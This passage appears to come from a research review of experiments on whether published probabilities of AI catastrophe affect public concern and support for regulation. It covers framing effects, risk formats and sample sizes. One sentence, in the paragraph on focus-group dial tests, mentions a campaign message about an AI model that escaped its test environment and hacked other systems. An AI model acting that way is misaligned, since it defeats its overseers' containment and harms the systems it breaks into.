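| Text | Average change in concern | Average change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion, including the 5% figure | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI systems that take their goals literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Analogy of a child who must hire someone to run a company | 1.36 | 1.60 |
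| Story of a gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Among the 25 people who read the expert text, 80% reported more concern and 72% reported more support for regulation. One person reported less support. Wilson concludes that short texts can readily change opinion, but his answer options favoured that result. Three of the five options were increases and one was a decrease, so someone clicking at random would report an increase 60% of the time and score 1.0 on average. The purpose of the study was also obvious, and his friends and family may well have known which answer he hoped for. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the reported change came from the texts.

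These problems affect comparisons between the four texts less, because all readers answered the same questions. The differences between the texts are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern and p = 0.40 for regulation). The expert text ranked second for concern and last for regulation, but with 25 people per text, these rankings are weak evidence.

Wilson's study therefore gives no sign that a 5% figure makes people complacent when it comes with strong warnings. It can't rule out a complacent minority, because the 95% confidence interval around one person in 25 (4%) runs up to about 20%. His result is also compatible with a fall in estimates like the one in the AI Impacts experiment. A reader could lower her own estimate to match the experts' and still become more concerned because experts take the danger seriously at all.

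### Studies without a range of probabilities

Several larger studies ask people about AI risk and regulation but do not vary the stated probability of catastrophe. Most recently, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety.

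This experiment shows what kind of regulation people want, but not whether a 1% or a 50% chance of catastrophe would make them want more of it. Participants all read about both the benefits and the risks of AI before each set of choices, and the experimenters did not vary the chance of catastrophe. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but this is a correlation, because those people already held that view when the survey began. The finding is also based on a general rating of AI as an opportunity or a risk, not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

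A similar design could answer the missing question of whether people value a cut in the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% more than a cut from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers could add experts' estimates of that chance, with and without the regulation, to each proposal.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes more relevant questions. Respondents estimated the probability that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two, and chose between accelerating AI progress, maintaining its pace, slowing it or pausing it indefinitely. Their answers can show whether people with higher estimates more often want a pause. But people who dislike AI companies might already want a pause and then give a high probability to match.

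The Harvard event described earlier has a related problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after a talk and discussion. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The complacency claim assumes that belief and priority move together, and they did here, but both rose, and they did so in response to an hour of argument. Nate Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so attendees may have felt some pressure to answer as he wished. No one randomly assigned them to hear a low or a high probability.

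In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to articles that differed in how fearful or hopeful they were. She asked them about a federal agency to regulate AI and a six-month pause in some AI development. She did not vary the stated probability of a catastrophe.

Researchers often register experiments in public databases before running them, so a test of p(doom) figures could be listed there before its results are published. The related entries in the American Economic Association's registry mostly concern work and the economy. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (Betai and Chen, 2025) has six information arms and a control arm. *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement* (Scartascini, 2025) covers planned survey experiments on policy preferences in Latin America, and *AI Beliefs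 and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a planned study of the effect of economic literacy. The most similar entry, *Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025), is an information experiment on how Americans see the long-term future and scientists' climate projections, due to end in January 2027.

### Hypothetical probabilities and acceptable risk

Researchers could also ask people to suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 10% or 50%, and then ask whether they would support a pause or a licensing law. No published survey appears to have done this for AI. The method would test how support depends on the probability, regardless of whether people believe experts.

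An experiment using hypothetical probabilities would also need far fewer people. If each 10-point increase in the believed probability of catastrophe adds 3 points of support for regulation, as assumed earlier, people who accept a hypothetical 50% should be almost 15 points more supportive than those who accept 1%. An experiment could usually detect that difference with about 180 people per group. Each person should see only one probability, since someone who has just answered for 1% may feel obliged to express more support at 50%. People may still react differently to a hypothetical probability than to a real one in the news.

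A survey could instead ask people for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for the technology's benefits. The answers would show where the thresholds described in the previous section lie, and so whether lowering a published figure from 5% to 1% should affect support. There seems to be no such survey for AI either.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even some very small risks, and almost all consumption in scenarios where the risk starts near zero and keeps rising. By that standard, even a 1% chance is cause for concern. But the planner is an ideal decision-maker who cares about everyone's future welfare, and the public may reason quite differently.

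### How large a direct test would have to be

Based on rough numbers from these studies, a direct test would need to be much larger than either of the small ones. If people start with an average estimate of 24%, as in the AI Impacts experiment, and move 32% of the way toward a stated figure of 1%, their average estimate falls by about 7 points. If support for a measure such as licensing falls 3 points for every 10-point fall in that estimate, it drops by about 2.2 points. Detecting that drop would take about 8,000 people per arm, or about 4,100 if researchers also asked the policy question beforehand.

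An experiment with five different figures and a control arm would therefore need almost 25,000 people. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 respondents from Prolific, and at that rate the sample would cost about $39,000. A longer survey would cost more, but many research funders and advocacy groups could afford $39,000.

Measuring a lasting effect would be much harder. If the weight were 0.13, as Roth and Wohlfart found after two weeks, support would fall by 0.9 points. Detecting that would take nearly 49,000 people per arm, or about half as many if they also answered a policy question beforehand. It would be easier to show with an equivalence test that any lasting effect is smaller than 3 points, but if support did fall slightly, the test would need more than the 4,760 people per arm calculated earlier.

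## How the form of a number changes what people make of it

The 24% average in that calculation comes from people who answered with a percentage. In other surveys, the American public's estimate ranges from one in 30 million to 26%, and much of the gap comes from how researchers ask the question. Readers can also come away with different impressions of the same risk when it is written as "1%" or "1 in 100".

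### The public's estimates

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then used a statistical model to estimate how all US adults would answer. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. The experts' 5% is therefore well below the estimates of half the population but above those of the large group at 1% or less.

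In April the same organisation had offered verbal options instead of numbers, and an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". If the two questions had been otherwise identical, at least 16% of adults would have called extinction "not at all likely" while putting its probability at 15% or more. The comparison is rough, because the April poll asked about 50 years or less and the June poll about the period to 2100. But some people seem to use 15% to mean "unlikely".

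Lina Khan may have done so when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that a New York Times podcast asked Khan for her p(doom). By his account, she replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%.

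The public's percentages also seem to depend little on how bad the outcome is. In its May–June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, compared with 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. The public's 35% is only a little over twice its 2023 median estimate for the death of everyone. Superforecasters' estimates for the two outcomes, 70% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of more than 180. The surveys were years apart and had different deadlines, so these comparisons are rough.

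### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside its 2022 tournament. It first asked 912 college graduates to give probabilities as percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and an American newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X".

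| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The institute introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall. People may well have anchored on the examples, several of which were extremely rare events. When the researchers later removed the rarest example, several people chose the new rarest. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such people could be badly miscalibrated, or could just be trying to say that they think the risk is very low.

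Percentages also anchor people's answers. People mostly see them in elections and weather forecasts, where they tend to fall between 5 and 95, and many respondents may never consider writing 0.001%. It is unclear whether either median reflects what the graduates believed.

Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then gave her the lightning figure of 1 in 300,000, and she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000. But this is only one anecdote, and nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a known frequency. In 2024 the institute was testing different question formats on rare events whose frequency is known, but it had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people so far.

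Because the graduates' two answers differ so much, an information experiment that showed one of them a single figure could count as a test of reassurance or of alarm, depending on how the researcher asked for her prior. Suppose she sees the superforecasters' 0.38% and gives it a weight of 0.5. If her prior is her first answer, 2%, her estimate falls to about 1.2%. If her prior is her second answer, the superforecasters' figure is more than 100,000 times higher, and her estimate rises to about 0.19%.

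A stated p(doom) is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes, and even weaker evidence of how worried they are. Researchers can compare answers across experimental groups if everyone uses the same format, but a 10-point fall in a percentage has no fixed meaning outside that format. The earlier assumption that each 10 points of belief adds 3 points of support for regulation also depends on the format. Asking directly about policy avoids much of the problem, and Karger raises the possibility that people's views on what to do hardly vary with how researchers ask for their probabilities.

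The form of a question affects experts' answers too. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked AI experts either for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year by which it would reach a given probability. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed for every milestone, and the researchers averaged them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar contradiction among the public. People asked about 2100 put the chance of AI with subjective experience by then at 60% (the median), while people asked when the chance would reach 90% said by 2075.

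Nobody appears to have given AI experts the lightning examples and asked them to complete "1 in X" for extinction. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most already had considered views, and for superforecasters, because they are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but the public's answers fell so far that even a much smaller effect could reduce the experts' 3% to a fraction of 1%.

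### Comparisons and risk ladders

People also have trouble reading small probabilities. In experiments reported in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical facility and tested whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. People needed fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. It helped to show them comparison scenarios along the probability scale, such as fatal car accidents, that they already had feelings about.

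Kunreuther and colleagues explain this by "evaluability", the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea that a number affects a judgement only if people can tell whether it is high or low. Most people know that a 40°C day is hot, but few know whether one accident in a million plant-years is a lot. People who can't tell may judge by how bad the accident sounds, which looks like probability neglect, or treat the chance as zero. According to *High Stakes Decision Making*, many residents of potential nuclear waste sites dismiss the risk as negligible.

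If this applies to AI, an experiment that shows each person one figure, with nothing to compare it to, might find the same support for regulation at 0.38% as at 5%, even though people would care about the difference if they understood it. That result would then be weak evidence of how people respond to a newspaper article that compares the figure with the risk of flying.

Public health agencies often print a "risk ladder", a vertical scale with low exposures at the bottom and high ones at the top. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, studied ladders for radon and asbestos in the home and found that people saw the same level of risk as more threatening when it was higher on the ladder. A ladder can therefore mislead, because its designer can move a risk up by leaving out the worse ones above it. A p(doom) of 1% might be near the top of a ladder that ends at 5%, but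 it would be near the bottom of one that extends to Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%.

The spacing of the numbers on a scale matters too. *The Improbability Scale* proposes replacing small probabilities with −log₁₀(p), so that each extra point means a tenfold smaller chance. The table adds four AI estimates to some of the paper's examples.

| Event | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a 7 with two dice | 1 in 6 | 0.8 |
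| AI researchers' median for extinction or similar disempowerment | 1 in 20 | 1.3 |
| College graduates' AI extinction estimate, as a percentage | 1 in 50 | 1.7 |
| Major failure on the next Space Shuttle launch | about 1 in 200 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters' AI extinction estimate | about 1 in 260 | 2.4 |
| Being struck by lightning within a year | about 1 in 250,000 | 5.4 |
| College graduates' AI extinction estimate, as "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | 7.5 |
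| Winning the Powerball jackpot | about 1 in 125 million | 8.1 |

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, often quoted as reassuring, is close to the chance that a Space Shuttle launch would end in a major failure. On an ordinary percentage scale, it would look almost the same as the chance of winning a lottery jackpot. The alternative scale is only a proposal, and it gives safer events higher scores, which might well confuse people.

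### Frequencies, breakdowns and ranges

The review *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) concludes that people generally see a risk as smaller when written as a percentage ("5%") than as a frequency ("1 in 20"). They also tend to see a frequency as less risky when its first number is small, so "1 in 20" seems safer than "5 in 100". *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) found the opposite for medical risks, which people judged to be higher when written as "1 in X" than as an equivalent frequency with a larger first number.

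The review recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and advises against comparing two risks in the "1 in X" form. Readers can easily mistake 1 in 260 for a bigger risk than 1 in 20 because 260 is the bigger number. The superforecasters' and AI researchers' estimates are easier to compare as "4 in 1,000" and "50 in 1,000".

The finding that frequencies seem riskier is compatible with the college graduates' tiny "1 in X" answers, because the tasks were different. The graduates had to produce a number, with examples in the millions in front of them and no upper limit on X. Someone who reads "1 in 20" only has to react to it, and may picture the one case in 20.

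Breaking a risk into its causes can also change how likely it seems. People judge an outcome less likely after learning the separate probability of each pathway to it, which psychologists call the Unlikelihood Effect. A report that splits a 1% risk into 0.4% from AI systems that escape control, 0.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.3% from war might therefore seem more reassuring than one that gives only the total. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and ran six new preregistered ones. They found that much of the original effect came from a small subset of people who gave extremely low estimates. These people may have misread the individual probabilities, in which case a clearer layout could remove most of the problem.

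A single figure also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the question behind the 5% median ranged from 0% to 70%. When he put the same question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

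*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that giving a numerical range did little to reduce people's trust. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty around facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

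This result is encouraging but may not carry over to p(doom). A range around a migration statistic reflects the precision of a measurement, while 0–70% reflects disagreement among experts about whether there is a serious danger at all. Readers could focus on the 70% or dismiss the whole range. The range might also make them less complacent, since an estimate of 5% is hardly reassuring when some researchers say 70%. No experiment seems to have tested which of these reactions occurs.

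### One per cent, shown four ways

A newspaper reporting that experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% could write the figure as "1%", "1 in 100", or "99% safe", or print the 1% beside the risk of driving.

The review's evidence suggests that "1 in 100" should seem somewhat more dangerous than "1%". But frequencies work best when they count something, such as patients who take a drug, and there is only one Earth. Some readers may take "1 in 100" to mean that one person in a hundred will die, rather than that there is a 1% chance everyone will. If so, the frequency could sound milder than the percentage.

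Of the ways to state a 1% chance of extinction, "99% safe" will probably sound the most reassuring. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, described the same lung cancer treatments by how many patients survived or by how many died. Surgery carried more immediate risk than radiation, and 18% of respondents preferred radiation when they read about survival, compared with 44% when they read about deaths. "99% safe" would also be inaccurate, because the other 99% includes futures in which AI kills millions of people without causing extinction.

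The effect of comparing a 1% AI risk with driving depends on whether the newspaper uses the lifetime risk of driving or the risk per trip. About one American in a hundred eventually dies in a road accident, which equals the AI risk, so readers who accept the risk of driving may feel they can accept the AI risk too. The chance of dying on a single trip is about 1 in 4 million, using the figure in the seat-belt study, which makes the AI risk 40,000 times as large. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but they ignore that a car crash kills only a few people and that drivers choose to drive.

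For AI, researchers have tested only how the format of a question affects the probability that people state, and the answers differ by an enormous factor. The predictions about how readers would react to the four versions are extrapolations from medicine, chemical plants and household hazards. No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI risk in different forms and then measured worry or support for regulation. AI Impacts used a single wording, which called the experts' 5% "substantial", and 5% without that description might have had a different effect.

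Such an experiment would be simple to run but might need to be large. Detecting a 2-point difference in support for licensing between people shown "1%" and people shown "1 in 100" would require about 9,800 participants in each group.

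## Experiments with alarming and reassuring messages about AI

Much larger experiments have varied the tone or subject of messages about AI, but not the stated probability of catastrophe. They offer indirect evidence on the complacency claim, because if good news about AI lowers support for regulating it, a low p(doom) might too. But most of these experiments test only alarming messages, and the few reassuring messages describe benefits or remedies without calling catastrophe unlikely.

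### Headlines about catastrophe, present harms and benefits

Critics of p(doom) often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

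A control group saw no headlines. The other three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about catastrophic risks from AI, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

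The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With so many tests, a few would look significant by chance, so they also calculated p-values that correct for this.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
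| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about present harms fell by 0.42 points in May, but this fall did not recur in June. The June result has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction from present harms was probably small.

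The group that read about benefits comes closest here to testing reassurance. But the article's text gives estimates only for the catastrophe headlines, because the distraction hypothesis concerned those headlines. It shows results for the groups that read about benefits or present harms only in a chart of average ratings from June. If the estimates for the benefits group were as precise as those in the table, the June experiment would usually have detected a change of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

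Hoes and Gilardi also asked questions more directly related to regulation. They asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign it, and in May they added questions about AI governance. The article reports none of these results, but the data are public, so anyone could check whether headlines about benefits lowered support for governance. With about 750 people per group in May, a comparison would usually detect a difference of at least 7 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly.

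A null result would not show that the stated probability of catastrophe has no effect on support for regulation. A headline about AI diagnosing cancer contains no information about the chance of extinction, and it could make AI seem more powerful and therefore more dangerous.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, respondents rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried about present risks", though none of these ratings measures worry directly. The equal impact ratings are strange and suggest that a ten-point scale captures differences in severity poorly.

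### Good and bad news about AI's energy use

A smaller experiment does report how good news affected support for regulation, although the news was about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts gave the good news that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The other two gave the bad news that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other cited a news article.

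The table combines the two versions. All the scales run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will benefit the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Expected effect of AI on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
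| Expected future use of AI chatbots | −0.6 | −9.3 |

Good news lowered support for regulation by nearly as much as bad news raised it, but both estimates are imprecise. In one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, the p-values were 0.069 for good news and 0.027 for bad news. Both would be above 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval for good news runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. The paper's abstract states that good news lowered support for regulation, though the main text reports that the effect is not significant at the 5% level.

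Support for regulation differed by 9.7 points between readers of good news and readers of bad news, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 if the five groups were equal in size. The news therefore affected support. It is harder to tell how much of the gap came from reassurance and how much from alarm, because the control group was only about half the size of the combined good-news group or the combined bad-news group.

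Bad news also changed beliefs more than good news did. In both cases, support for regulation moved by about a fifth of a point for each point of change in belief. The evidence is weak because the intervals are wide, but it gives no sign that people ignore reassurance when forming views on policy. If the same holds for catastrophe, a low stated probability would slightly reduce support, provided people believed it.

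But the two messages differed in subject as well as tone. The good news was about buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general and named ChatGPT. This could explain why the bad news made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity but the good news did not make them noticeably more optimistic. The good-news text also attributed much of the possible saving to public policy, which may have limited the fall in support for regulation. Even an optimistic reader might reasonably want strict rules on AI companies' energy use.

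Demand effects probably inflated the changes in belief, since the survey asked people what they thought of AI's environmental impact after they had read a text about it. Ceiling effects were less of a problem, because support for regulation averaged 42 in the control group, which left room for it to move in both directions.

Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made little difference. This may not hold for p(doom), where a warning from someone who builds AI could surprise readers more than one from an outside scientist. All four texts also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale, perhaps because learning one striking fact made them realize how little they knew.

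Information about AI can also raise support for regulation without much changing people's own demand for AI. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 respondents, about half of whom were told that unrestricted AI tools erode quantitative skills. Their belief in AI's benefits for those skills fell by 0.43 standard deviations. The information had almost no effect on their demand for AI tools, but it raised their support for collective restrictions. A study of complacency that measured only people's own use of AI would have missed this increase in support.

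### Fear, hope and trust in safety measures

All three articles in Johanna's experiment, described earlier, explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article focused on the danger, the hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Among people who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were not significant. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

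Readers of the hopeful article were less alarmed than readers of the fearful one, but no less supportive of a regulator. Johanna's analysis suggests this was partly because they thought regulation would work better and partly because they found the article more credible. The result fits the idea that people value a law by how much danger it would remove. It also suggests that the effect of a low p(doom) could depend on the policy. A figure that made people less afraid might reduce support for a pause while barely affecting support for an agency.

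Johanna's experiment provides limited evidence for this. She used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results. If the groups were equal in size, each had 300 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. She warns that she ran too many tests without firm hypotheses. Even the hopeful article introduced the danger as real, so no participant read that it was slight.

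Alarming messages can also weaken trust in the measures that regulation relies on. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly compared ways of describing AI, but they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe AI risks and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. After reading the packet, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. People who lose confidence in safety tests might see less point in making them mandatory, or might want a ban instead, but the researchers did not ask about policy.

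The safety-testing result is less secure than that ratio suggests, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. The 718 people who read neutral articles answered the same two sets of questions and could have served as a control group, but for the Doomsday packet, Hou and colleagues analysed only the change among its own readers. They also found no clear change in whether those readers expected humans to lose control of AI, which is surprising given that they had just read several pages about catastrophe.

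### Which theme people find most compelling

Campaigners for AI regulation have to decide whether to mention extinction. The Seismic Foundation, which hopes to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

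Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public" and recommends that campaigners talk about jobs, children and relationships instead. It argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more readily with dangers that relate to their own lives.

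The test supports the ranking but not the conclusion about mobilisation, because the survey had no control group and measured neither policy support nor action. When people must choose between messages, one theme has to come last, even if all of them work. For example, extinction could rank last even if messages about it led an extra 10% of readers to sign a petition, as long as messages on other themes, such as jobs, led slightly more to sign. The ranking could also look the same if none of the messages led anyone to sign.

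Seismic's focus groups suggest that the most compelling message may not be the most mobilising. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can greatly lower a theme's average score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message in which an AI therapist made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people chose the other two as best and worst about equally often.

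A stronger test would show each theme to a different random group. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the UK research organisation Social Change Lab, planned message experiments with eight conditions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the organisation's March 2026 trial, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and reported their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. This makes it more likely that extinction is a weak opening message. But a lower score than other harms does not show that reading about extinction made people less willing to act than reading nothing.

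Campaigners may not have to choose one theme. The polling firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 and recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of messages worked with all the groups. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and these did not compare the sequence with a control message.

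If people support regulation mainly because they worry about jobs and children, a low stated probability of extinction can't reduce that support by much. The people most likely to become complacent would be those who want regulation mainly to prevent extinction, and none of these tests identifies them.

### Opinion before and after a warning

The largest reported rises in support for regulation come from studies without a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch people in December 2022. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated the chance again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

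In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more articles and videos on Americans, showing each to about 50 people. *AI X-risk in the News* reports how much participants' average estimates and concern rose.

| Article or video | Rise in extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN video | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC video | 9 | 1.3 |
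| The Economist video | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Concern did not rise in proportion to belief. The Fox News video raised estimates as much as The Economist's did, but raised concern only half as much. With 50 people per item, some of the differences between items are probably due to chance.

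The same respondents also gave their views on a pause in training AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, then the leading model. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share who wanted laboratories to pause for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. In most of the surveys, people also became more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on the issue. Yudkowsky's article, which called for AI development to be shut down, produced one of the two largest increases, so there is no sign here that an extreme warning made people give up.

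The 13-point rise in support for a government pause is too large for changes in estimates to explain. Estimates rose by about 7.6 points on average across the seven items. If each 10-point rise in estimates adds 3 points of support, as assumed earlier, that accounts for only about 2 of the 13 points. Much of the rest may come from arguments for a pause in the items themselves, which may have persuaded participants as much as the danger did. The CNN and CNBC videos, which were followed by the highest support for a pause, both presented an expert arguing for one.

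Demand effects may also explain some of the rise, since people answered the same questions twice with a warning in between. There is some evidence that they don't explain all of it. In the December 2022 study, support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, so respondents did not endorse every response to the threat.

Self-selection was probably a smaller problem, because the respondents came from Prolific, where people sign up to take paid surveys on many subjects. They were still unrepresentative, as a commenter on the results noted that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Ceiling effects mattered little, because fewer than a quarter of respondents supported either pause at the start.

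The same articles might have less effect now, because more readers have heard the warning before they enter a study. The Observatory also asks people to name three possible causes of human extinction, and the share who mention AI rose from 7% in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023 to 34% in 2026 (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 2026).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the study of the Harvard event described earlier, reports that 82% of the 89 matched attendees had at least moderate prior exposure to the arguments. They had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys with the same wording.

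That left almost no room for agreement to rise. Agreement reached 96% afterwards, a net change of two or three people. The share who strongly agreed had more room to rise, and it rose by 12 points, or about 11 people. If the event had made some attendees complacent, strong agreement would probably have fallen first.

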